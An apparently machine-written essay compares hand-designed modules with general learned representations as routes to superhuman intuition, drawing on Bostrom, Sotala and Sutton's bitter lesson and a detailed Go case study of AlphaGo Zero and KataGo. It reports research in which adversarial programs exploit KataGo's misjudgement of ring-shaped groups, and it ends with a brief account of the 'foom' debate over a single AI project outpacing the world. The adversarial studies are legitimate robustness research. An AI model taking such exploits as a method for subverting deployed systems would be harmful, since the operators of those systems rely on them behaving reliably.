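# Hand-designed modules and general learned representations as routes to superhuman intuition

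## The idea of superhuman intuition and two ways to build it

In discussions of artificial intelligence, superhuman intuition means fast judgement, better than any person's, that a system reaches without working through explicit steps. The idea is part of the wider debate about superintelligence, an intellect far above the human level. Much of that debate is about speed and scale, because electronic parts switch faster than neurons and people can copy a program any number of times. Superhuman intuition instead concerns the form in which a mind holds what it knows.

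A person who opens a door sees a table, two chairs, which chair is nearer, and a cup about to fall, all within a fraction of a second. A person given the positions of forty atoms in a molecule cannot see its energy in the same way, and a programmer looking over two hundred lines of unfamiliar code cannot see what it will do. People can work out both answers, using chemistry software for the energy and tracing the program line by line. Could a machine see them directly? If so, would the representation it needs come from people who build in their knowledge of the domain, or from a general network that learns it from data?

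Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who studied chess masters, regarded intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation gives access to something in memory, and that memory supplies the answer. The counterpart in a neural network is the judgement it produces from an input in a single pass. Search, by contrast, explicitly explores alternatives, such as by looking ahead through possible moves or writing out a chain of reasoning.

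A representation is the internal form in which a system encodes its input, and it makes some questions easy and others hard. For example, the last digit of 7,340 shows that it is divisible by ten, but checking this in binary requires division. Divisibility by eight is easier to check in binary, where every multiple of eight ends in three zeros, than in decimal, where most people would need to work it out on paper. A mind has a representational advantage when its way of encoding a domain lets it judge directly what another mind must work out slowly.

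### The argument in four premises

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, interprets quality as the ability to do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice. On this reading, such a mind need not beat people at what they already do well.

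Bostrom develops the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have some cognitive capacity with people who lack it. He then extends it to "possible but non-realized cognitive talents", abilities that no human brain has. One advantage he lists for digital minds is dedicated software, comparable to the human visual system, for domains where people must rely on slow general reasoning. He speculates that philosophy has progressed so slowly because the human cortex is ill suited to it.

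Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Human fast judgement rests on special representations, such as those of the visual system.
2. Other domains have structure too, and for many of them human brains have no comparable representation.
3. A machine could have one.
4. Having it would give the machine more than a gain in speed.

If all four hold, there could be machines with a fast, reliable grasp of matters that people can only approach step by step.

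The human evidence for special representations is good. Some people of otherwise ordinary abilities cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, which suggests that the skill depends on its own circuitry and that general intelligence cannot replace it. V. S. Ramachandran and Sandra Blakeslee described a patient with neglect, a condition in which people lose awareness of part of their visual field. A mirror showed her a pen that lay on her neglected left side. She knew that it was a mirror and what mirrors do, but this general knowledge did not help her find the pen. When the examiners asked her to take it, she claimed that it was behind the mirror and tried to reach through the glass.

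Children acquire such a capacity when they learn to understand number. Susan Carey has described how two-year-olds understand the word "one" but no other number word. They learn "two" six to nine months later and "three" some months after that, and soon afterwards they grasp counting in general. An otherwise bright adult who never grasped counting could not understand mathematics or the sciences that need it.

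But a selective deficit doesn't show that the impaired ability has its own evolved module. Dyslexia impairs reading and spelling in people at every level of intelligence, yet writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have shaped an organ for it. The brain must therefore build fluent reading through practice, from machinery that evolved for other purposes. Antikythera's *7 Ourselves*, a chapter of an online book on intelligence, goes further and treats the picture of the brain as a set of labelled blocks, one for each sense, as old-fashioned. The human case therefore supports the claim that fast judgement needs a suitable representation, but leaves open whether evolution or a designer has to supply it in advance.

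Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) makes the most explicit case for new representations in machines. Sotala defines a mental module as a part of a mind that specialises in processing a certain kind of information. He argues that specialised modules beat general ones because a problem in its general form has infinitely many possible solutions, and a system with no predisposition towards the right ones gets lost among them. Similarly, many problems in computer science are intractable in general but have efficient algorithms for special cases with useful properties. A mind that could design its own modules might then outperform biological minds in any domain, even on hardware no better than theirs. Improvements to the module that designs modules would have a disproportionate effect.

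Sotala treats a new sense as a special case of a new module. Vision extracts what stays constant as the raw signal varies, so a blue object looks blue in both yellow and red light. Other domains have their own constants, and Sotala borrows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of a sense for source code. Software is a natural candidate because, as the engineer Fred Brooks observed in 1987, nobody can picture software the way they picture a building, and any diagram of a program covers only a small part of it.

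The idea stretches to whole models. Meteorologists run weather simulations outside their heads and can study only a little of the output at a time, which makes subtle errors hard to spot. If such a model were part of the mind, its owner might take in the relevant details all together, as people take in a photograph. (Scientists already turn their data into coloured maps, and a coloured map is a way of borrowing the visual system for a job it did not evolve to do.)

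Sotala builds a limit into his own efficiency argument, which is that specialisation helps only to the extent that a problem has regularities to exploit. Some problems have none that anyone can find. Cryptographers, for example, design hash functions, which turn a file into a short string of digits, so that no shortcut leads from the string back to the file. If they have succeeded, no module will give a mind an intuition for reversing them. The premise that other domains have usable structure therefore needs checking domain by domain, and molecules look far more promising than hash functions.

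Sotala's efficiency argument also does not justify the word "designing". It shows that a good solution must exploit the structure of its domain, but not that somebody has to write that structure in. He says that a module need not be innate or sit in one place, and that it is defined by the formal character of the information and of the operations on it. A module in this sense could just as well be learned. Experimenters have given people belts that buzz on the side facing north, and devices that turn camera images into prickles on the tongue, and wearers can learn to use the new signal although nobody designed new cortex for them.

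Some nonhuman minds plainly have representations that humans lack. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's examples of superhuman performance in narrow domains: bats with sonar, calculators with arithmetic, and chess programs with chess. The bat is the best example here because it hears the shape of its surroundings much as people see theirs. A calculator carries out a procedure very fast. A chess program may be strong because it judges positions well or because it examines an enormous number of them, and one cannot tell which from its results alone.

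### Pen, paper and enough time

In a note, Bostrom himself raises a serious objection to the premise that a better representation gives more than speed. A person with pen, paper and enough time can carry out the steps of a Turing machine, the idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and so can compute anything a computer can. On this view, quality superintelligence is only a very large gain in speed.

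Participants in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* gave several replies. One was that people make too many mistakes to simulate a machine for long. This is true but probably irrelevant, because a calculation can include enough redundancy to survive occasional mistakes. A better reply was that following a procedure and finding it are different abilities. A monkey with an extremely fast universal computer may know that it wants bananas but have no idea what program would get them. Humans would do better, but they would still be limited in their ability to decide what to compute.

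How long "enough time" is also matters. Suppose one pass through a modest neural network takes a billion multiplications, and a careful clerk does one every ten seconds without rest. The clerk would need about 317 years to produce one number for one molecule, and it would be odd to say the clerk had judged the molecule. Intuition is also useful because it is fast enough to use constantly. A chemist who could see energies would look at a hundred thousand candidate molecules in an afternoon and let the results guide the next idea.

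Another reply is that making a mind faster shortens every task by the same factor, while improving its quality produces sudden gains in particular tasks. A person running a thousand times faster would see rooms and do long division a thousand times faster, but the long division would still be the slower of the two. The discussion's example of a gain in quality was an approximation algorithm, a program that finds a nearly optimal answer when finding the exact optimum would take too much computation. Making the program ten per cent faster shortens each job slightly. Once it can guarantee answers within 15 per cent of the optimum, anyone who needed an answer that good suddenly needs far less computation to get it.

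Another participant pointed out that the two kinds of gain are hard to tell apart. If a new method needs about n log n steps where the old one needed n², the gain looks like speed. But the saving grows from a factor of three for ten items to about 50,000 for a million, so in a large search through designs or theorems the user would experience it as a better mind. This seems right, and it suggests keeping one part of the objection, that unlimited patience could settle any computable question a machine's intuition could. Unlike a faster clock, though, a better representation reduces the work needed for some computations and leaves others unchanged.

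Shanahan (2012) includes a similar condition in his definition of AI with more than human sophistication, which must not be attainable just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. Anders Sandberg (1997) had already made the point to Bostrom in *Re: Genius dogs*, with the example that a dog's mind uploaded to a computer could run for millennia and would still be a dog's mind.

### Two routes to a representation

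Suppose the argument goes through. The representation still has to come from somewhere, and here the terms of machine learning become useful.

Many rules fit any finite set of examples. The sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number doubles the last, and with 7 if the steps grow by one. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. It can come from the network's architecture, the training procedure, or the choice of data.

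One important kind of inductive bias is equivariance, the property that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way. In symbols,

f(g·x) = g·f(x),

where x is the input, f the function that the system computes, and g a transformation such as a rotation. Let x be a town map and f(x) the arrow that a hotel clerk draws on it from the hotel towards the station. Turn the map by ninety degrees and then draw the arrow, or draw the arrow and then turn the map: the result is the same. If the clerk writes down the distance to the station instead, turning the map changes nothing. That special case, f(g·x) = f(x), goes by the name of invariance. A network with a guarantee of this kind never has to learn from examples that north-facing and east-facing maps depict the same town.

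The first route to superhuman intuition is built-in structure, where engineers put knowledge of a domain's structure into a system's inputs, modules or architecture before training. The second is to take a general architecture, one used with little change across many domains, and let it learn the structure from data and computation. The standard example of a general architecture is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

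The two routes are not cleanly separate, because even general learned representations start from symmetries that somebody chose. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) lists biases that common network designs already carry. Convolution, which slides the same small filter across an image, brings equivariance over space. Recurrent networks bring equivariance over time, and graph networks bring it over entities and their relations. Soft attention, the central operation of the transformer, brings equivariance over permutations, which means that shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way. Where order matters, designers add labels for position.

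Engineers can also build the same knowledge into a system in different ways. To make a network's answer independent of where an object sits in a picture, they can use convolutions followed by pooling, which merges neighbouring values, or average the network's predictions over many shifted copies of the picture. They can also keep the network as it is and train it on shifted copies, which is called data augmentation. With augmentation, the architecture does not enforce this independence, but a person still had to know that shifting an object doesn't change what it is.

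### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known case for the general route is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from reward by trial and error. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform other approaches by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponential fall in the price of computation. Researchers tend to work as though the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But massively more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.

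Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical models defeated systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks made hand-programmed detectors for edges and generalised cylinders obsolete. Each time, he argues, built-in knowledge helped in the short run and pleased the researcher, but its benefits then levelled off and it hindered further progress.

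Sutton thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so he wants designers to build in the "meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", by which he means search and learning. He wants them to leave out what people have already discovered, including simple ideas about space, objects, other agents and symmetries, and to let systems make discoveries themselves, as people can. People often shorten his essay to "more computation beats cleverness", which omits the advice about what to build in.

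Two details complicate the use of the essay as a guide to intuition. First, Sutton favours search as well as learning. The 1997 chess victory supports general methods but provides very little evidence about fast judgement, since the machine won by looking at huge numbers of positions. Second, Sutton lists symmetries among the things to leave out, but he also notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. He counts these networks as a success for learning, which they were compared with the older systems, but people built the symmetry into them.

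In rough notes on the essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks that even the chess example, IBM's 1997 machine Deep Blue, is a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million positions per second at its peak and scored them using roughly 8,000 features. Many of these features came from expert study of chess, including analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost. One feature concerned rooks blocked by a pawn that could capture another pawn, and the Deep Blue team thought it was critical in the second game against Kasparov.

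Nielsen mainly objects to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim that general methods are ultimately the most effective, because it could mean in five years or in a hundred. He guesses, while acknowledging that he has no evidence, that a purely self-taught chess program built in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue. He adds that better algorithms based on human understanding have brought more progress in factoring large whole numbers than faster chips have. The factoring example is a fair objection to treating Sutton's lesson as universal, though a factoring algorithm is a procedure rather than a form of intuition.

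Nielsen quotes two scientists who describe the strongest limit on the bitter lesson. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist, reported that some problems in lattice field theory, where physicists simulate quantum fields on a grid, are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once the network enforces the right symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. These were remarks on social media, not measurements. Still, Rezende's suggestion can be tested, and it poses a problem for the argument for hand-designed modules, because the domains where a new intuition would be most valuable include many whose structure nobody has worked out, which leaves a designer little to build in.

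### What "no free lunch" does and does not imply

The no-free-lunch theorem for machine learning, which Goyal and Bengio credit to David Wolpert and others, counts against the hope for a perfectly general learner. Suppose an input consists of three yes-or-no facts and the output is a single yes or no. There are eight possible inputs, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible functions from inputs to outputs. If a learner is given the correct output for six of the inputs, four functions match that data, one for each way of filling in the two remaining outputs. On each unseen input, two of these functions output "yes" and two output "no".

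Whatever the learner predicts, it is therefore right for half of the remaining functions. Averaged over all 256 functions, every learner scores 50 per cent on inputs it has not seen, whether it is the most sophisticated network or a coin toss. A learner that does better on some functions must do worse on others. Goyal and Bengio conclude that generalisation requires some set of preferences over functions and that no learning algorithm is completely general-purpose. The "universal" learner proposed in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* is consistent with this conclusion because it starts from a prior, an initial weighting of possible models.

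The theorem does not refute Sutton. It averages over all functions, nearly all of which are patternless tables that no physical process would produce. If real-world functions tend to have some regularity, a weak preference for regularity can be right in almost every case that matters. The theorem does not establish how specific that preference must be or whether a person has to supply it. A preference can itself be learned. Goyal and Bengio, for example, count self-supervised pre-training, in which a network first learns to predict parts of its raw data, as an inductive bias. Sutton's search and learning methods also have biases, and no theorem of this type can settle whether he is right that broad ones suffice.

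Goyal and Bengio's more useful contribution is to measure built-in structure by how much data it replaces. They describe priors as "training data in disguise". A good prior replaces additional examples, in some cases perhaps exponentially many, and a learner with a weaker prior can make up the difference with more data. The harm from a wrong prior is most visible on large datasets, where a learner without that prior would have been corrected by the data. Even a correct prior may help less as the dataset grows.

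The choice between hand-designed modules and general learned representations can be framed as a question of how much training data it takes to replace built-in structure. Built-in structure should help most where examples are scarce or hard to obtain, and its advantage should shrink as examples accumulate. Whether the advantage disappears entirely has to be measured. One relevant quantity is the scaling exponent, which describes how quickly error falls as computation, data or model size grows.

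Goyal and Bengio lean towards more structure. Their main hypothesis is that larger datasets and more computing power are important but insufficient, and that deep learning needs further biases, inspired by human conscious thought, to cope with new situations. For example, they propose that networks should treat knowledge as small reusable pieces and changes in the world as local interventions. They concede that how to combine such biases efficiently in one system remains an open question. These biases are also much broader than a symmetry of molecules, and in that respect their position is closer to Sutton's than the usual opposition suggests.

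### Do language models follow the lesson?

Many people have cited Sutton's essay to justify ever larger language models. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked him whether such models fit its argument, and Sutton was ambivalent. He said that they clearly use massive computation and scale up to the limits of the internet, but that they also build in large amounts of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relies on human knowledge and loses to a more general one.

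Patel countered that one could start from a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton granted that this is possible in principle. But he argued that in every earlier case one could also have started with human knowledge and scaled afterwards, and in practice this always turned out badly. The reason, he speculated, was that people became attached to the knowledge approach. His prediction may be wrong, and the history he cites is mostly about hand-written features, which differ a good deal from a network trained on a large body of text.

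The exchange shows that the phrase "built-in human knowledge" is ambiguous, since it can refer to a model's architecture or to its training data. A language model's architecture is general and contains very little hand-designed linguistics, which places it on the general route. But the model also relies heavily on human discovery, because its training data are an enormous record of what people have found worth writing down, in representations that people devised.

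Sutton's remarks on generalisation support the same conclusion. He thinks gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, will find a solution to the problems it has seen, but that nothing in it favours solutions that carry over to new ones. When networks do generalise well, he told Patel, "The researchers did it", by trying things until they found a representation that worked. Patel countered that language models had gone from failing at basic sums to solving Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that nobody knows what these models had already seen, and that if only one solution fits a whole class of problems, finding it is no evidence of good generalisation. His claim about gradient descent is stronger than the evidence he gave for it. But he is right to count the researchers' work, since a "general" architecture may reflect years of human selection that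 no diagram of it shows.

When Patel asked him whether the lesson would still hold once machines did the research, he called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not apply to the next seventy years.

### Four questions for each case

To tell whether a given system supports one route or the other, one needs answers to four questions.

Besides the architecture, people may supply hand-made input features, the rules of a game, augmented data, and training examples that record human skill. Even with no built-in features, a system can still learn human skill from a million expert decisions.

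A network sometimes learns the structure that designers used to build in, sometimes a different structure that works as well, and sometimes a patchwork of shortcuts. It can score well in all three cases, so good scores alone don't show what it learned.

A network's intuition is superhuman if a single pass, without search, does better than people who have as long as they like to think. A system that beats every person with the help of search may still have ordinary intuition, which the search then corrects. A network that only matches a slow physical simulation, but does so in a millisecond, also deserves attention, since no person can do that at a glance.

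An intuition learned from data may fail out of distribution, meaning on cases unlike its training data. Goyal and Bengio contrast E = mc², which holds whatever else changes in the world, with an equation in which a country's output grows five per cent a year, plus some noise. The second may fit past data perfectly and still fail as soon as conditions change. An intuition of that sort would no longer be superhuman when applied to a new kind of molecule.

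## Go: removing human knowledge from a superhuman player

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the group comes off the board. A typical position allows about 250 moves, far too many for a program to try every continuation, yet strong players notice promising moves almost at once. Go is useful for comparing the two routes because engineers have built similar programs with a lot of human Go knowledge, with almost none, and with some of it added back.

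### How a Go program divides the work

A modern Go program combines a neural network with a search. For a position s the network computes

(p, v) = f(s),

where p gives a probability for each move and v estimates how likely the current player is to win. Both come from a single pass, so they are the program's intuition. The search, known as Monte Carlo tree search, then builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. At each branching it follows the move with the highest value of

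Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions already reached through that move, P is the probability the network gave the move, n is the number of visits to that move, N is the total number of visits to all the moves, and c is a constant.

Suppose c is 1.1 and the search has made 100 visits. The favourite move has P = 0.5, 80 visits and an average of 0.55, which gives a score of about 0.62. A less obvious move has P = 0.05, 3 visits and an average of 0.50, which gives a score of about 0.64, so the next visit goes there. If the resulting positions look good, its average rises and the search keeps returning to it. If not, its bonus shrinks and the search goes back to the favourite. When the visits run out, the program plays the most visited move.

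The search therefore relies on the network both to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. It can correct an inaccurate initial assessment if the network evaluates later positions accurately. An error that persists throughout the line of play is much harder to correct.

Earlier programs searched without a neural network and judged positions by playing random games to the end. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* puts them at about the 90th percentile of casual human players. It puts the first convolutional networks for Go at the 75th percentile without search, and later ones at roughly the 98th.

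### What AlphaGo took from people

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo's training drew on 30 million positions from human expert games. One network learned to predict the experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself, and another learned from self-play games to predict the winner. Designers also supplied hand-made input features, which were quantities computed from the stones that they knew mattered in Go. The program still played some positions out to the end with a faster, cruder move predictor.

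AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, used none of this. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network that starts with random weights and receives only the stones on the board and the recent history of the game. The program plays itself, with 1,600 simulations of search for each move, and the network then trains on the results by minimising

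(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner, z. The second penalises move probabilities p that differ from π, the proportions in which the search visited the moves. The third keeps the network's weights, θ, small. The network's intuition is therefore largely the stored result of earlier search. It learns to produce in one pass what its predecessor needed 1,600 simulations to work out, and a search that starts from the improved network finds better moves still.

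After 36 hours of training, the new program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while the older version used 48. Silver and colleagues also trained the same architecture on human games. This network predicted expert moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first day of training.

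An intermediate program, AlphaGo Master, used the new architecture and training method but started from human games and used hand-made features and the old playouts. A larger AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11 after 40 days of training. Because the programs differed in several ways, it is unclear which kind of human help made Master weaker, or whether Master simply had less training. The result does show that a program could do without all of that help.

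### What AlphaGo Zero kept

Silver and colleagues list the domain knowledge that the program still used. It had the exact rules, which it used to generate legal moves and score finished games. Its input had the shape of a 19-by-19 image. Because rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing important, its designers added rotated and reflected positions to the training data and randomly rotated or reflected the board during search. They also presented every position from the point of view of the player to move, because the rules are the same for both colours except for the compensation that the second player receives.

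The network got the symmetries mostly through data augmentation, and convolutions added equivariance to shifts in position on the board. Supplying this knowledge required no Go strategy or playing experience, only the rules of the game and the symmetries of a square.

The design of the network also mattered a great deal. Replacing AlphaGo's plain convolutional network with a residual one, a design from image recognition in which each block adds a correction to its input, raised the rating by over 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Merging the move predictor and the position evaluator into one network added around 600 more points. Researchers were now applying their ingenuity to neural networks instead of Go, and their designs could be used for other problems. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same self-play design also learned chess and shogi.

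AlphaGo Zero found many standard corner sequences by itself and eventually favored variations that were new to professionals. But it mastered ladders only late in training, although they are among the first things beginners learn. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board with repeated threats, and a single distant stone can decide whether the group escapes. AlphaGo Zero started with no built-in knowledge that stones far apart could be part of the same tactical problem.

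### How strong is the network without search?

Silver and colleagues tested the final network without search by having it always play its most probable move, and it reached an Elo rating of 3,055. With search, at five seconds a move, the same network reached 5,185. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, and the one that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3,144.

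By the Elo formula, the bare network would win a little over a third of its games against the program that beat Fan Hui using search on 176 graphics processors, and about one in fifty against the program that beat Lee Sedol. The network plays at a professional level, but its intuition is not superhuman if the standard is that it must beat people using one pass per move while they think as long as they like.

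Later networks did not obviously change this. KataGo, an open-source program discussed below, trained for far longer, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated the strength of a 2022 version. Without search it came out at about 2,738 on a scale of professional players, the level of a weak professional. With 8 simulations a move it would rank within the world's top 500, and beyond 128 it would be superhuman. At 512 it would stand over 600 points above the best human. These figures come from chains of matches between programs and assume that ratings add up neatly along the chain, so they are rough. (The main text of the same paper calls the bare network "competitive with top professionals", which is more generous than its appendix.)

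The network's intuition may still exceed human intuition. Professionals also read ahead, sometimes for hours in a tournament. A network that plays at the level of a weak professional without examining any continuations probably has better intuition than that professional, although these tests did not include people who had to move instantly.

The small amount of search KataGo needs also suggests that superhuman strength in Go comes from good judgement with a modest amount of checking. KataGo passes the best humans with something like a hundred simulations a move, whereas Deep Blue needed an enormous search to win at chess. Wang and colleagues found that ratings rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of simulations. In the figures they use for one older KataGo network, each doubling of search adds around 150 points. They also found that better networks have higher ratings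 at any given number of simulations, so a better network can match a weaker one that does some multiple of its search.

### KataGo: putting some knowledge back

AlphaGo Zero showed that a program can do without human Go knowledge, but not how much computing time that knowledge would have saved. David Wu, KataGo's creator, measured this in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). KataGo also starts from random play and uses no human games. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of the DeepMind method, after the equivalent of about 1.4 years on a single graphics card, compared with about 74 years for ELF.

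Wu restored several inputs that a Go player would recognise. They mark stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, and areas that are safe even if their owner never plays there again. He also trained KataGo's network to predict the final score and which player will own each point. The original method gives the network only the winner, a single bit for a game of perhaps two hundred moves. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the error on the ownership map shows which corner, so the network needs fewer games to correct the mistake.

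To see what each ingredient contributed, Wu removed them one at a time in training runs of about two days.

| Ingredient removed | Specific to Go? | Elo after equal training | Training time needed for equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full KataGo) | – | 1,329 | 1.00× |
| Varying the amount of search from move to move | No | 1,242 | 1.37× |
| Forced exploration, with its bad moves pruned from the targets | No | 1,276 | 1.25× |
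| Global pooling (whole-board summaries inside the network) | No | 1,153 | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1,255 | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and final score | Yes | 1,139 | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and two rules about passing | Yes | 1,168 | 1.55× |

Multiplied together, the two Go-specific ingredients speed up training by a factor of about 2.6, and the four general ones by about 3.6. Built-in knowledge of Go was clearly useful, but a project with about 2.6 times the computation could have made the same progress without it, much as one would expect if priors substitute for training data.

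The ablations stopped at roughly the strength of a human professional, which limits what they show about the bitter lesson. They cannot show whether the Go features would still help after a hundred times more training. Wu reports that the ownership and score targets were still helping when the runs ended. Global pooling and some other general techniques helped little early on and more later, and he suspects that their value would have kept growing.

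*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) takes the built-in route to its extreme. The language model Claude wrote all 1,480,274 weights of a network for the small 9-by-9 board, using ideas such as capture, escape and connection, and never ran the network on a position. The network won 85.2 per cent of its games against an equally large network that had learned from 710,000 games of self-play. That opponent had little training, however. In the study that this one replicates, the equally large network learned from 20 million games. Encoded knowledge can evidently replace a fairly large number of training games on a small board, but a single run does not support a stronger conclusion.

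In mid-2024 KataGo was still the strongest open-source Go program. Its networks had grown from 20 residual blocks to as many as 60, but they were still convolutional, and some of their input features were designed by hand. Volunteers contributed the computing power for self-play. Its best networks came from a general learning method supplemented with a small amount of Go knowledge, and Wu kept adding more when someone discovered a weakness.

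### Rings of stones

Wang and colleagues found a large weakness in KataGo. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network while planning but could not read its weights. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games by getting it to pass too early, which lost the game under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games it played, so they trained another against the patched program.

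The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group and then captures the whole ring. Training it took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched network playing without search. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, which puts it far above the human level, the adversary won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched version and 97.3 per cent against the ordinary one. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations a move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

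The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by exploiting one particular misjudgement. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses just one move before the adversary captures the ring. Search helps only a little because the same network evaluates the positions that search reaches.

People can also use the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the game records and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The adversary also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against.

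KataGo fails here on positions unlike those it was trained on, even though its average play is far beyond any person's. The failure also exposes a problem with built-in knowledge, which is that people can supply only what they already know matters. Wu gave KataGo information about ladders because every Go player knows they matter, but nobody gave it information about rings because the weakness was apparently unknown. Many professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited it.

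### Built-in locality or learning?

Convolutions are an obvious possible cause, because their small filters cover only neighbouring points, while a large ring links points that lie far apart. Wu suggested that the network learns a local procedure for deciding whether a group is alive, and that the procedure fails on larger groups. For example, each stone might pass its neighbours a running count of the group's safe points. The count would be correct along a line, but around a ring the same points could be counted twice. No one has shown that KataGo computes anything like this, but Wang and colleagues found a few channels in layer 26 of the network whose activity changes sharply when changing a single stone breaks the ring.

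KataGo's global pooling gives every part of the network averages and maximums over the whole board. These summaries contain little information about which stones connect to which, so global pooling does not settle the matter either way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the suspicion by training a Go program with a different architecture, a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can exchange information with any other from the first layer. The program learned only from its own games. It was slower to train than a convolutional program and weaker for the same computation, but with 32,768 simulations a move it reached roughly the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

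The transformer is also vulnerable to rings. An adversary fine-tuned against it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations a move. The original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional KataGo, won 2.5 per cent at 512 simulations with no further training. That share is small, but one would expect such a weak player to win no games against a sound opponent. The transformer misjudged ring positions even on 11-by-11 boards.

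So the weakness doesn't require built-in locality, though locality may make it worse. Tseng and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer was stronger than a convolutional network of similar size and handled a set of ring positions better, but was still vulnerable. They also say that a much deeper transformer might not have the problem at all.

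Their preferred explanation is self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent who tries to build rings, so a rule that works for ordinary groups can go uncorrected for millions of games. But adding examples of rings did not cure the weakness, as it should have if their absence were the only cause. From December 2022 KataGo's training included games that started from ring positions, at first 0.08 per cent of all games and later a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Tseng and colleagues then trained a new one that used a larger and more oblong ring and won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations.

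They also tried a more thorough fix, with nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat all the attackers it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, still won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations, again with a ring. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 simulations, so the defender's training had given some protection. The last attacker in the series, which had trained for longer, won 42 per cent at 65,536 simulations.

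An amateur who has seen one of these rings can defend against the rest, because they understand the general idea of a group that forms a circle. The trained networks seem to have learned something closer to a separate defense for each shape of ring. That counts against learned representations, at least those that come from this kind of self-play.

Hand-built knowledge would not necessarily have done better. Another adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations by getting it to give away two stones that it then could not recapture, because the recapture would have repeated an earlier position. KataGo's inputs explicitly mark illegal repetitions on every move, but the network had not learned how to use this information.

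### What one game can prove

AlphaGo Zero also became evidence in an older argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. They had debated whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson thought this unlikely, partly because he expected capable AI to need many specialised components and a large stock of knowledge, which no single team could assemble quickly.

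In October 2017 Yudkowsky argued, in a post republished as MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate. Centuries of human Go knowledge were supposed to be the kind of asset that slows a newcomer down, but DeepMind discarded all of it and built a simpler system that played better. In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to playing far above their level, without any self-improving AI. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo is not a general intelligence.

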